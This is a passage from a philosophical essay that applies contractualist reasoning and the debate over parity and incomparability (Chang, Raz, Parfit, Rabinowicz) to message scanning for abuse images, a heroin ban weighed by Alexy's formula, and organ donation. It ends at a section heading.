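Suppose a widow writes to her sister about an illness and attaches a photograph of her garden. The company's software computes a short code from the photograph, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Nothing matches, and no person learns anything about the widow, her sister or the garden, so it is hard to say what her complaint would be.

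Scanlon's view of privacy suggests an answer. In *Thomson on Privacy* (1975), he replied to Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, such as rights over one's property and body. Scanlon thought that the various rights of privacy rest on a common interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion. Nobody can be on guard all the time, so people need conventions about where others may not look or listen, and they need to be able to rely on others to follow them.

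Whether reading someone's message wrongs them depends heavily on convention. A postman who reads a postcard wrongs nobody, since everyone knows that others can read what they write on one, but he does wrong if he steams open an envelope, even if it contains only a shopping list. A society could draw the line between open and private messages elsewhere, but without some line, people who wanted privacy would have to protect every conversation themselves.

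Until December 2020, the EU's rules on the confidentiality of electronic communications did not cover messaging apps or web-based email. On 21 December, a new legal definition brought these services within the rules, so companies could no longer rely on their old legal grounds for scanning messages. Under the interim regulation, the earlier practice cannot by itself justify scanning now.

Contractualists can challenge a society's conventions by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them, given what the alternatives would mean for other people. If a government announced that officials would read all future letters, nobody could claim to have relied on the old rule, but people would still have strong reasons to reject the new one.

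Part of the widow's complaint is about lost assurance, like that of the nurse who could no longer rely on quiet nights. Nobody learns anything about her from an automated match, but the scanning changes what she can count on. She may lose very little if she trusts that the software looks only for known images, but she loses more if she suspects that the company could use it for other purposes, even if it never does.

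### From one automated match to a human reader

Companies could examine the widow's messages more and more closely, in stages like these:

1. Software compares one picture with a list of known images.
2. It compares all her pictures and videos.
3. It also looks for new images of abuse.
4. It also searches her text for signs of grooming.
5. Employees look at whatever the software flags.
6. They also read a random sample of her other messages.
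7. They read everything.

The current exemption covers the first five stages, with conditions. Software that scans text may look only for patterns that point to possible abuse, and must not be able to work out what the messages are about. A person must confirm a new image or a case of suspected grooming before a company reports it. Known images don't require this confirmation, so the least intrusive kind of scan can lead to a report that no person has checked.

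Experts disagree about how often this would harm an innocent person. TechRadar's *Chat Control* describes a letter in which more than 600 scientists argue that software for matching known images is less precise than its makers claim and could lead to false accusations. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organisation, has called such worries misconceptions about how detection works.

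The scientists say that nobody can currently build a reliable system for detecting new images or grooming with error rates below a few per cent. Suppose the widow sends 10,000 messages a year, and the software checks each one separately and wrongly flags 2 per cent of them. If company employees look at everything it flags, they will read 200 of her messages a year. Their review protects her from false reports but reduces her privacy, and a high error rate can move her much of the way from purely automated scanning to having people read her messages.

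The seven stages are too far apart for Chang's argument, and they differ in more than one respect. A finer series varies only the number of innocent messages that employees read. Let U*n* be the widow's complaint against a rule under which they read *n* of her 10,000 messages each year, and let C be a child's complaint against a ban on scanning. Under the ban, the child would face a 1-in-20,000 risk of abuse that any of the scanning rules would prevent. These numbers are invented. In practice, more intrusive scanning might also prevent more abuse, but the example holds the child's risk fixed so that any change in the comparison comes from the widow's complaint.

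The child's complaint seems clearly stronger than U1, the widow's complaint when employees read one of her messages a year, since that is a small loss. Let us assume that the widow's complaint is stronger when employees read all 10,000. A reader who disagrees can lower the child's risk until it is. At some number in between, perhaps 3,000, neither complaint seems stronger even after careful thought. This is still so if employees read 3,001, so the small-improvement test suggests that the complaints weren't equal at 3,000.

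### The chaining argument

Chang's argument in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) gives a reason to doubt that the complaints are incomparable at 3,000 messages. Her example is about artists. Mozart was plainly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. If no slight improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, then Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Yet neither seems more creative than the other, and the small-improvement test suggests that they are not equally creative.

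For the widow and the child, the argument runs as follows:

1. U1 and C are comparable, because C is stronger.
2. Each complaint in the series differs from the next by a small amount in one respect.
3. When two complaints are very different in kind but comparable, a small change in one respect cannot make them incomparable.
4. So every complaint in the series is comparable with C, including U3000.
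5. U3000 is neither stronger nor weaker than C, and they are not equally strong.
6. So they are comparable in a fourth way, which Chang calls being "on a par".

Step 4 depends entirely on step 3, which is intuitively plausible. We can compare the child's risk with the reading of 1,000 messages. Reading one more may change how the two complaints compare, but it would be odd if it made them impossible to compare.

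Step 5 is open to the ignorance reading, since one complaint might be stronger without our knowing it. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, answers with cases where people can't easily be wrong. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. You have authority over how things taste to you at the moment, so missing information doesn't explain why you can't rank them. Chang argues that if the options themselves can make this choice hard, they may also make choices hard where nobody has such authority.

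That step to other cases is weak, because a legislator can't find out how strong the widow's complaint is by examining her own reactions. Chang replies that a decision requires practical certainty, meaning enough confidence for the matter at hand, rather than knowledge. Someone going to work can be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights, but she needs to be far more confident that she did not leave a baby in a hot car. Chang accepts that practical certainty is harder to reach when the stakes are higher, so it will be hard to reach about scanning, where children's safety is at stake.

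### Is the argument a sorites?

The chaining argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap, or sorites. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so a single grain must also be a heap. That conclusion is false, so something must be wrong with the claim that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, although it looks true each time we consider it.

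A similar argument applies to "stronger". The child's complaint is stronger than U1, and it seems that no single extra message could change that, so it would also be stronger than U10000. But we assumed that the widow's complaint was stronger at that end of the series. So the relation between the complaints must change somewhere in the series, however small the steps are. If small steps can take us from "stronger" to "not stronger", we need a reason to think they can't take us from "comparable" to "incomparable".

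Chang recognised the danger and argued that "comparable" is not vague in the way "heap" is. In *Heaps and Chains* (2014), Luke Elson replied with a dilemma. If "comparable" is vague, step 3 is probably attractive for the same misleading reason as the claim about grains of sand. If it is precise, either it stops applying at a sharp border somewhere in the series or it applies all the way along, and the argument gives someone who believes in incomparability no reason to choose the second option.

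A defender can reply that everybody knows one grain isn't a heap, but nobody knows independently that U3000 and C are incomparable, so the conclusion doesn't refute the argument here as it does in the heap case. This is true, but it offers little support, since a form of reasoning that sometimes leads from true premises to an absurd conclusion isn't reliable merely because its conclusion is plausible this time.

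Critics can also say where step 3 fails. It may fail when people enter the process, because going from no human readers to one may introduce a new kind of intrusion, even if that reader sees only one message. The series above avoids this difficulty by starting at U1, but a sudden loss of assurance could cause the same problem later. Suppose the widow can ignore the reviewers until they read about one message in ten, and then stops mentioning her illness to her sister. She loses a lot at that step even though the reviewers read only slightly more messages, so step 2 is false there. Chang's defender would have to find a series in which assurance also declines gradually.

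The other criticism applies even if every step is small. Suppose the child's complaint has a strength of 100 and each message read adds *w* to the strength of the widow's complaint, so that U*n* has a strength of *n* × *w*. Suppose also that reasonable people weigh privacy and safety differently, that every value of *w* from 0.02 to 0.1 is reasonable, and that one complaint is stronger than the other only if it is stronger on all these values.

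| Messages read | Strength of the widow's complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 18 to 90 | The child's is stronger on every value |
| 3,000 | 60 to 300 | The values disagree |
| 6,000 | 120 to 600 | The widow's is stronger on every value |

At 999 messages, the child's complaint is stronger on every value, and at 1,001 it is stronger on only some. If "comparable" means that one complaint is stronger or the two are equal, then adding two messages has made them incomparable, and step 3 is false. Chang could reply that complaints on which reasonable people disagree in this way are on a par, and therefore still comparable. But the numbers fit either description. To prefer hers, we would already have to believe that there is a fourth relation, which the chaining argument was meant to prove.

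To answer the argument, anyone who says there is a gap still has to explain why it begins at about one point in the series and not another. The range of reasonable weights is one explanation. But they don't have to accept a fourth relation just because the ends of the series are easy to compare.

### What the middle of the series could be

Joseph Raz would say that the complaints at 3,000 messages stand in no relation of strength at all, which he called incommensurability. On his view, reasons still make each option worth choosing, and the agent's will settles the matter. The legislator may decide for the widow or for the child, but she can't claim that the balance of reasons required her choice.

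On Chang's view, the two complaints are comparable and the legislator can know how they compare. They are on a par, and parity is a relation as basic as "stronger", "weaker" and "equal". Derek Parfit also thought that some comparisons are neither exact nor impossible, so her disagreement with him is easy to miss.

Parfit called two things imprecisely comparable when the difference between them has some size but no unit could measure it. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives the example of achieving a lifetime's goal and eating a gourmet meal. The achievement does far more to make a life go well, but it makes no sense to say that it does 6.4 times as much. Similarly, reading all the widow's messages is a much worse intrusion than matching one photograph, though nobody could say by what factor. At 3,000 messages, Parfit could describe the complaints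 as imprecisely equal, meaning that they are close in strength and no better measurement would make the comparison exact.

Chang accepts that comparisons can be imprecise, but she objects to Parfit's apparent assumption that imprecise equality is a kind of equality. The series makes this assumption doubtful. U3000 and U3001 can both be imprecisely equal to C, although U3001 is stronger than U3000. They could not both be equal to C in the ordinary sense, just as two lengths of the postman's confinement could not both be equal to the same complaint. Chang concludes that imprecise equality is a fourth relation, which Parfit should have called parity. If she is right, she and Parfit disagree about how to classify the relation, not about how the widow's complaint compares with the child's.

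"Rough equality" is an older expression, which James Griffin used in *Well-Being* (1986), and people still disagree about what he meant. Chang once thought his idea was much the same as hers, but in a footnote to the same article she says she now suspects he meant some kind of indeterminacy in value. Thomas Hurka used the expression for something closer to Parfit's imprecise equality. If Chang's later reading of Griffin is correct, there may be no determinate answer to which complaint is stronger at 3,000 messages, and the difficulty resembles the borderline cases of vague words.

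In *Value Relations* (2008), Wlodek Rabinowicz develops an idea of Joshua Gert's to explain these relations through the preferences that people may have. On his account, one thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two things are equally good if everyone ought to be indifferent between them. Two things are on a par if preferring the first and preferring the second are both permissible. They are incomparable if it is impermissible to prefer either or to be indifferent, so everyone ought to have a gap in their preferences.

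The range of values for *w* can illustrate this account. Someone who sets *w* at 0.02 gives priority to the child at 3,000 messages, and someone who sets it at 0.1 gives priority to the widow. If both priorities are permissible, the complaints are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense. He and Chang both accept that there can be parity, but he defines it by what people may prefer, while she takes it to be a basic relation that explains why they may choose either.

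Rabinowicz's definition makes parity less mysterious to people who already accept that reasonable preferences can differ. However, it is easier to accept that differing preferences are permissible when people choose desserts or careers for themselves. A legislator who prefers privacy decides what risk somebody else's child will face. If a third party's preferences are to settle the matter, we would want to know why those preferences have any authority over the child.

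### Where the accounts give different advice

On all these accounts, the legislator should permit scanning if employees would read one message a year and forbid it if they would read all of them. In the middle of the series, one more message read could decide the matter only if the complaints were exactly equal.

| Account | How the complaints relate at 3,000 messages | What the legislator may do |
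|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | Equally strong | Toss a coin, but let any small addition decide |
| Incomparability (Raz) | In no relation of strength | Choose either, without claiming that reasons required it |
| Parity (Chang) | On a par | Choose either, or commit to one and so gain a reason to keep to it |
| Imprecise equality (Parfit) | Near in strength, with no exact difference | Choose either |
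| Rough equality, as indeterminacy (Griffin, on Chang's later reading) | Neither determinately stronger | Choose either, perhaps arbitrarily |
| Permissible preferences (Rabinowicz) | Each ranking is permissible | Adopt either ranking, and accept that others may adopt the opposite one |

Parfit and Chang differ mainly in how they explain the relation. Both can say that the complaints are close enough for either choice to be reasonable, and neither gives the legislator any further fact to look for. Raz would let her make the same choice, but he would deny that the complaints are close in strength.

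Chang's advice differs from Raz's once the legislator has made her decision. On Chang's wider theory of choice, a person who faces options on a par can commit herself to one of them, and the commitment gives her a new reason to favor it. A person who has committed herself to a career in philosophy may have most reason to stay in it, even though the alternative was no worse at the start. It is less clear how this works when one person makes the commitment and another bears the burden. A commitment to privacy may explain why the legislator votes consistently, but it does not obviously weaken the child's complaint.

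Chang also argues that if it is indeterminate what someone should do, it is always rational to settle the question arbitrarily, so the choice would not really be hard. She takes this as a reason to reject indeterminacy as an explanation. A defender of the Griffin reading can answer that a rule about who suffers which burden needs a fair procedure even where there is no determinate answer. Whether one may toss a coin could depend not only on how the options relate but also on how important the decision is, as the survey answers about living abroad for one year or for 25 suggested.

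On Rabinowicz's account, by contrast, if both rankings are permissible, a government that favours scanning and one that opposes it can each be right to hold its view, and neither has to accuse the other of overlooking something. Where scanning is voluntary, it seems that one company could also scan and another decline without either making a mistake. But users and children cannot apply their own rankings and have to live with whichever one the company or the legislature adopts.

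Contractualists face a more serious problem if the widow and the child may each rank their own complaint first. Both complaints might then be sufficient to reject the rules they oppose, and the legislature would do wrong whatever it decided. A contractualist could avoid this by saying that a complaint is sufficient only if it is stronger than every complaint against the alternative, which would make both rules acceptable. The same choice between views would arise if the complaints were exactly equal, so calling them on a par, incomparable or imprecisely equal doesn't settle it.

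The accounts also differ when a legislature decides more than once. Suppose employees read 2,000 of the widow's messages under the first law. The legislature then bans scanning, and later replaces the ban with a law under which employees read 3,000 of her messages and the child is no better protected than under the first law. If the ban is neither better nor worse than either scanning law, each change looks permissible by itself. Yet the widow ends up worse off than under the first law, and nobody is better off.

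If the first law and the ban were exactly equal, the second change would be a mistake, since the new law is worse than the first and so worse than the ban. On Rabinowicz's account, anyone who prefers the ban to the first law must also prefer it to the new law, which is more intrusive than the first and protects nobody better. A legislature that keeps to one permissible ranking will therefore never make both changes. Chang can reach the same result if the legislature has committed itself to the ban. Followers of Raz or Parfit need to add a rule, for example that nobody should move to an option worse than one they have already given up.

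The EU changed course twice within four months in 2026, when the Parliament let the old exemption lapse and then agreed to a new one. These changes do not show that anyone acted irrationally, since the new rules differed from the old ones and many of the votes may have reflected political bargaining. France told the Council of the EU (2026) that it found the new rules' exclusion of encrypted messages very broad, but it agreed to the rules so that companies could resume reporting abuse. A legislature that treats each such choice as open should still compare the new rules with the exemption it let lapse, as well as with the ban they replace.

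## A ban on drugs: deciding by a margin or by coarse grades

A legislator who cannot find the exact point at which privacy outweighs safety may look for a method that does not require finding it. She could count a burden as decisive only when it is much worse than the burden on the other side. Or she could sort burdens into a few grades, such as light, moderate and serious, and compare the grades. The philosopher Peter de Marneffe used the first method to defend a ban on heroin. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed the second for constitutional courts, which also rule on drug laws.

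Suppose a baker takes heroin on some Saturday nights, is always at work on Monday, and doesn't neglect anyone. A ban would let the state punish him for something he enjoys. If heroin were legal, a schoolgirl would be more likely to try it, and might lose interest in everything else for years. He stands to lose some liberty under a ban, and without one she risks losing most of the opportunities that adults expect to have.

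### The burdens principle

Douglas Husak and de Marneffe each wrote half of *The Legalization of Drugs* (2005). Husak, a legal philosopher, argues in his half against punishing drug users. Hawk, in a review also titled *The Legalization of Drugs*, quotes de Marneffe's "burdens principle", which holds that a government that adopts a policy limiting a person's liberty violates her moral rights "if and only if" the policy imposes on her a burden "substantially worse than the worst burden anyone would bear" without it.

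The words "if and only if" make this a complete test of whether the ban violates the baker's rights. He needs to show only that his burden is substantially worse than the schoolgirl's, and if it isn't, no other objection to the ban can establish a violation. The schoolgirl cannot use the test, because legalising heroin would not limit her liberty.

Let *b* be the baker's burden under the ban, *w* the worst burden anyone would bear without it, and *m* the margin that makes a difference substantial. The ban violates his rights when *b* > *w* + *m*. De Marneffe gives no figure for *m*, and adding *m* to *w* makes sense only if burdens come in amounts. Otherwise someone has to judge directly whether the baker's burden is much worse than the other.

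Like Scanlon's 1998 theory, the burdens principle uses pairwise comparison. But on Scanlon's view, the baker can reasonably reject the ban if his complaint is even slightly stronger than anyone's complaint against the alternative, whereas under the burdens principle a slightly heavier burden is not enough.

### De Marneffe's argument about heroin

In his chapter *An Argument for Drug Prohibition*, de Marneffe writes that the only good reason for banning drugs is that some people will be worse off if drugs are legal. He counts only "independent" harms, the ones drug use would cause even without a ban. Harms that the ban itself creates, such as the risk of criminal liability, can't be a reason to keep it, because legalisation would remove them.

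He argues that heroin is so pleasurable and so damaging to motivation that legalizing it would lead to much more abuse. Children would suffer when their parents neglected them, and if they took the drug themselves as adolescents. An age limit would not fully protect them, because a drug that is easy for adults to buy is easier for adolescents to get. In another review called *The Legalization of Drugs*, Grill (2007) describes de Marneffe's worst case, in which a child with heroin-using parents starts using heroin too, to escape the pressures of adolescence.

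De Marneffe concludes that at least one person's reasons to prefer living under a ban outweigh everyone else's reasons to prefer legal heroin. He could show that the ban violates nobody's rights by showing only that the baker's burden is not substantially worse than the schoolgirl's. He makes the stronger claim because a government can respect everyone's rights and still have no good reason for what it does.

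De Marneffe's conclusion depends on penalties that are "gradual and proportionate". In a 2006 post on Leiter Reports, a philosophy blog, Wolff notes that de Marneffe agrees with Husak that no one should go to prison for taking heroin. Grill thinks de Marneffe still considers some punishment for possession essential to an effective ban. Wolff and Grill can both be right if users face fines or unpaid work. The baker has a fairly mild complaint against a fine, but with a year in prison he could lose the work and family life that de Marneffe wants to protect for the schoolgirl. Grill asks how anyone can compare a life destroyed by heroin with one destroyed by prison, and de Marneffe avoids the hardest version of that question by keeping users out of prison.

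De Marneffe doesn't think drug use is wrong in itself. In *Drug Prohibition and Liberalism*, another chapter of the book, he calls most of it a perfectly defensible form of enjoyment. According to Grill, de Marneffe and Husak would both legalise marijuana, LSD and ecstasy.

Grill also finds de Marneffe's position ambiguous. It could mean that a policy should improve the prospects of whoever is worst off, or that it should favour the person with the most to gain. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, the schoolgirl's life would score 40 under the ban and 20 without it, and the baker's 60 under the ban and 90 without it. The first reading supports the ban, because the schoolgirl is worst off either way and does better under it. The second supports legalisation, because the baker would gain 30 points from it, while the schoolgirl would gain only 20 from the ban. The burdens principle seems closer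 to the second reading, because it compares what people lose. Even so, losing 20 points may be a worse burden for someone who has few than losing 30 is for someone who has many.

### Husak's reply

Husak thinks de Marneffe compares the wrong things. He holds that the state may punish people only if they deserve it, and the baker may not deserve punishment even if punishing him would protect others. In *Reasons to Decriminalize*, Husak argues that decriminalisation is the just policy if there is no good reason to punish users, so he does not have to prove that drug use is valuable, though he thinks it is. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should Recreational Drug Use be Decriminalised?* (2012) reports that he compares the drug user to a fanatical sports fan, who need not justify spending every weekend travelling to matches.

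Grill complains that Husak never explains what makes someone deserve punishment, and that he takes it as obvious that deterring others is not enough. De Marneffe's counterexample is that a state may punish people for privately owning powerful military weapons, even if they have harmed nobody, because it has no other effective way to protect the public.

Husak also questions whether a ban would protect children. Hawk reports that Husak finds it peculiar to protect adolescents by punishing those who use drugs, and doubts that punishing adults would stop adolescents from starting. Even if it did, someone would have to show that the harm prevented was bad enough to justify imprisoning adults.

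He also lists seven drawbacks of prohibition. Some, such as the expense of enforcement and the damage to foreign policy, affect the public as a whole and give no individual a strong complaint. Others seriously harm particular people. Black Americans are far more likely than others to go to jail for drug offences, although rates of use are similar. Street heroin may be contaminated or unexpectedly strong, so the baker could die of a dose that a licensed seller would have labelled correctly.

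The risk of a fatal dose is the most serious of these burdens for de Marneffe's argument. The law creates much of this risk, so it counts against the ban, and death is worse than a loss of ambition. De Marneffe replies that better information about overdoses would reduce the danger. He also compares risks rather than outcomes, so he could say that a small risk of death, like the shopkeeper's, is a lighter burden than a large risk of a wasted youth.

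Other critics object to letting one person's burden decide the law. Hawk thinks this holds all of society hostage to a single individual's interests. The libertarian Mises Review objects that a ban harms people who want to buy or sell drugs in order to benefit others. A contractualist can reply that every available law burdens someone, and that the baker cannot assume a right to take heroin from the start, just as the trumpeter could not assume a right to play.

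### What the margin decides

Now let the penalty for each offence be a number of days of unpaid work. Suppose that neither complaint seems stronger at any length from 10 days to 40. The small-improvement test then rules out a tie. Under the burdens principle, the ban still violates no right, because the baker's burden is not substantially worse than the schoolgirl's at any of these lengths. The legislature does not need to know whether the complaints are on a par or incomparable, because the baker's is not much stronger in either case.

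This answer follows only because de Marneffe requires the baker to show a large difference. A legislature that shared Husak's suspicion of punishment could instead require the ban's supporters to show one, and ban heroin only to prevent a burden much worse than any the ban imposes. This is not Husak's own rule, since he asks what users deserve. A cautious legislature could also keep the existing law, whatever it is, unless changing it would prevent a much worse burden.

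| Rule | Baker's burden much lighter | Neither much heavier | Baker's burden much heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in favour of the ban (de Marneffe) | Ban violates no right | Ban violates no right | Ban violates his rights |
| Margin in favour of liberty | State may ban heroin | State may not ban heroin | State may not ban heroin |
| Margin in favour of existing law | A ban may replace legal sale | Existing law stays | Legal sale may replace a ban |

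The three rules lead to the same decision when one burden is much heavier, but to different decisions for the same burdens in the middle column. A legislature may have good reasons for choosing one of these defaults. Punishment is a severe thing to do to someone deliberately, which favours liberty, and people need to be able to rely on the law, which favours leaving it as it is. But these are further moral reasons, which the legislature has to defend separately.

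A margin also leaves an exact point at which the verdict changes. Suppose burdens had numerical values, with the schoolgirl's at 100 and the margin at 20. The ban would then violate the baker's rights if his burden were 121 but not if it were 119. Someone who finds a sharp boundary at 100 incredible has no reason to find one at 120 more believable. If "substantially" is vague, there is no sharp boundary, but for some penalties it is unclear whether the ban violates his rights.

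Legislatures can also misuse the margin by moving in small steps. Suppose parliament first sets the penalty at one day of unpaid work, then adds a day every year. If it compares only the added day with the risk that the schoolgirl still faces, the added day is never much worse than that risk. After some decades, the baker faces a penalty that parliament could not have introduced all at once. To prevent this, parliament must compare the whole ban with having no ban.

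### Alexy's formula

Under the legal doctrine of proportionality, a law that restricts a constitutional right must pursue a legitimate aim, be a suitable means to it, and be milder than any other means that would work as well. A court then asks whether the aim is important enough to justify the restriction. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* describes Alexy as one of the doctrine's most prominent defenders, who has significantly influenced the highest courts of Latin America. In *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*, published in German in 1985, he states the basic rule for the court's last question: the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

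He later turned the rule into a formula. For two competing principles *i* and *j*, here liberty and the protection of young people:

*W*ᵢⱼ = (*I*ᵢ × *A*ᵢ × *R*ᵢ) / (*I*ⱼ × *A*ⱼ × *R*ⱼ)

*I*ᵢ is how seriously the ban interferes with liberty, and *I*ⱼ is how seriously young people would suffer without it. *A* is the abstract weight of each principle, and cancels out if the two weights are equal. *R* is how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are. Alexy gives a light interference the value 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4. Reliability is 1 for assumptions that are certain, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for those that are merely not evidently false. If *W* is above 1, liberty takes priority, and if it is below 1, protection does. If *W* is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and the constitution leaves the choice to the legislature.

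Suppose a court grades the schoolgirl's risk as moderate. It grades up to 10 days of unpaid work as light, 11 to 30 days as moderate, and more than 30 days as serious. Suppose also that all the facts are certain and the two principles have equal abstract weight.

| Days of unpaid work | Grade of interference | *W* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Light | 1/2 | Protection takes priority |
| 11 to 30 | Moderate | 2/2 = 1 | Stalemate, and the legislature decides |
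| 31 or more | Serious | 4/2 = 2 | Liberty takes priority |

The penalty can rise from 11 days to 30 without changing the result, but at 31 days the court has to strike down the ban. The 31st day adds no more to the baker's burden than any other day, so the result changes only because of where the court set the cutoff.

The table also shows that a stalemate is not a tie. The baker's complaints against 11 days and 30 days both match the schoolgirl's, though the complaint against 30 days is plainly stronger. In this respect a stalemate resembles Parfit's imprecise equality, but two burdens can share a grade simply because the grades are wide, even if the burdens are not close in strength.

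Alexy also allows a nine-grade scale, which divides each of the three grades into three. This would produce fewer stalemates and smaller jumps, but a judge would have to tell the upper end of "moderate" from the lower end of "serious". If she can't do that reliably, the finer scale only makes her uncertainty harder to see.

### Where the numbers come from

When abstract weights and reliability are the same on both sides, any three rising numbers would give the same verdicts as 1, 2 and 4, since the court needs to know only which grade is higher. The choice of numbers starts to matter once the other factors differ. Suppose the interference with the baker's liberty is moderate and certain, while the harm to the schoolgirl would be serious but is only plausible.

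| Values for light, moderate, serious | *W* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 / (3 × ½) = 1.33 | Liberty takes priority |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 / (4 × ½) = 1 | Stalemate |
| 1, 3, 9 | 3 / (9 × ½) = 0.67 | Protection takes priority |

The facts about the baker and the schoolgirl are the same in every row. Alexy prefers doubling because he thinks interference with a right becomes harder to justify at an increasing rate as it becomes more serious. That is a reason against evenly spaced values such as 1, 2 and 3, but it supports tripling as well as it supports doubling.

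Combined burdens raise the same problem. Mather, in *Law-making and Incommensurability* (2002), points out that one kind of item may outrank each of two others without outranking the two together. Suppose the ban costs the baker a moderate loss of liberty and a moderate loss of privacy, and the schoolgirl's harm is serious. If a court adds up Alexy's values, the two sides are equal, at 2 + 2 against 4. With the values 1, 3 and 9, her harm is greater, at 9 against 6. The court can't determine which result is right from the order of the grades alone.

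### The German cannabis decision

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1994) upheld criminal penalties for dealing with cannabis as constitutional, holding that there is no "right to be intoxicated" exempt from ordinary legal limits. But it expected prosecutors to drop cases in which someone had a small amount for occasional personal use and endangered nobody else. Scientists had not settled whether a ban reduced harm better than legalisation would, so the Court left that assessment to the legislature.

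In the 2002 postscript to his book, Alexy uses the decision as an example of discretion over uncertain facts. He distinguishes this from the discretion a legislature has in a stalemate, when the facts are clear and the two principles balance. The difference affects what a legislature should do next, because research on cannabis might remove the uncertainty but could not break a stalemate.

The formula can blur this distinction. In the middle row of the last table, the stalemate arises only because the harm to the schoolgirl is uncertain. If new evidence made the harm certain, *W* would fall to 2/4 and protection would take priority. Weaker evidence of it would change the result only if the court downgraded it from "plausible" to "not evidently false", which would double *W* to 2. A judge who sees only the number 1 cannot tell whether to ask for more research.

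In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected new challenges to the cannabis ban from lower courts, because it found that they had not shown any legally significant change in the facts or the law since its earlier ruling. In practice, this requirement gives existing law an advantage like the one in the third row of the table of margins. The legislature could still change the law, and in April 2024 a new law allowed adults to possess limited amounts of cannabis.

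### The dispute over weighing

Francisco Urbina, in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017), argues that a court can say which of two things is greater only if both have some relevant property in different amounts. On this view, giving a penalty and an addiction the same grade does not show that they are equally serious. A judge may call the penalty serious compared with other restrictions on liberty, and the addiction serious compared with other harms to health, just as a bath and an oven can both be called hot without being equally hot.

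Alexy answers that judges grade both sides from one point of view, that of the constitution, so "serious" has the same meaning for liberty as for health. But to use the word this way, a judge must already have compared the baker's loss of liberty with the schoolgirl's loss of opportunity when assigning the grades. The judge can use the formula to record that comparison and to help treat similar cases alike, but it doesn't show that the two losses lie on a common scale.

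In *Comparing the Incommensurable* (2011), the legal scholar Virgílio Afonso da Silva defends balancing without claiming that there is such a scale. He argues that courts need only compare a particular restriction with a particular gain, rather than liberty in general with health in general, and that they can often do this without a common unit. A rule that makes the baker fill in a form before buying heroin, and so prevents many serious addictions, is plainly not disproportionate. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability* (2017), agrees that comparison is possible when one difference is large and the other trivial, or when one value clearly ranks above the other. He argues that it is not possible when both differences are significant and neither value ranks higher, as is true of the baker and the schoolgirl over much of the range.

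De Marneffe's principle does somewhat better here than Alexy's formula, because it requires only the judgment that one burden is much worse than another. Da Silva defends judgments of this kind, and they don't require numbers. Still, the fact that we can recognise large differences doesn't show that every smaller difference has a size.

Timothy Endicott, in *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), is more concerned with what judges do when there is nothing to weigh. If reason does not favour either side, a judge who declares one weightier seems to be imposing her own choice in place of the law. But somebody has to decide such cases, and there may be good reasons to give the task to an independent judge, so Endicott does not conclude that courts should stay out of all of them. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's theory does not represent how courts apply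 proportionality in general, so objections to his version need not count against the others.

Alexy at least has a clear answer to who should decide a stalemate, and Mather explains why it might satisfy a lawmaker. Mather writes that law-making is not precise, so when two options are roughly equal, either is acceptable. Even when they are incommensurable, he holds, either choice is rationally permissible, though neither is required. Boot thinks this understates the problem, because without determinate weights a public decision between important values cannot be fully and impartially justified.

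A contractualist needs a justification that the baker himself could not reasonably reject. The legislature's discretion explains why the court did not intervene, but not why he is the one who must give way. He might still have sufficient reason to accept a rule that leaves such cases to a vote, because he and the schoolgirl both need some law and neither complaint is strong enough to settle what it should be. He could reasonably ask the legislature to choose its margin or grades before it knows which side they will favour.

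## Keeping an organ: control of one's body against years of another's life

The baker might accept that a vote should settle whether heroin is legal, but he would be much less likely to accept that people could vote to take one of his kidneys, even if a stranger needed it more. Most people think control over one's body is different, and that nobody has to give up an organ just because someone else would gain more from it. But contractualists compare what people stand to lose, and the person who needs the organ often stands to lose far more.

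### Grey, White and the Greater Burden Claim

Derek Parfit put this problem to Scanlon in *On What Matters* (2011), with an example he called Case One. Grey could give one of his organs to White. If he did, Grey would die a few years earlier and White would live many years longer. As Scanlon quotes him, Parfit says most of us would find the gift admirable but would not believe that Grey has to make it. Parfit (1996) had already described someone who could save a stranger from losing an arm by bearing a great but lesser burden himself, and thought it plausible that this too would be admirable but not required.

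Suppose Grey would lose three years of life and White would gain 20. Parfit ascribes to Scanlon a "Greater Burden Claim", which says that nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. The nurse could use this claim against the trumpeter, and White can apparently use it against Grey. Let Keep be the principle that lets people keep their organs in such cases, and Give the principle that requires them to hand the organs over. Grey would lose much less under Give than White would under Keep. So Grey cannot reasonably reject Give, White can reasonably reject Keep, and Grey would act wrongly by keeping his organ.

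This argument would apply equally to Grey's money, belongings, time and energy, because it doesn't depend on the organ's being part of his body. Scanlon calls the resulting demand the General Narrow Benefit Requirement. It requires people always to give a benefit to someone who would gain significantly more than they would lose, and it is "narrow" because only the effects of a particular act count.

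White may also be much worse off than Grey. Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, argues that people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are. If White would die at 30 without the organ, and Grey would live to 77 even after giving it away, White's complaint is stronger still.

In the same paper, Parfit imagines doctors who can treat either Jack or some other patients. Jack will die at 30 without treatment and live to 70 with it. The others will live to 70 anyway, and treatment would give each of them five more years. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that the doctors should treat Jack even if there are eight or twelve others. If there were only one other patient, the choice would be easy. Yet few people think that this patient would have to give Jack an organ if doing so would shorten his own life by five years. The same number of years is at stake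 in both cases, but the treatment belonged to neither patient, while the organ is already part of one of them.

Like the trumpeter, Grey cannot simply claim a right, so Scanlon has to explain the difference by how different principles would affect people's lives.

### Scanlon's reply

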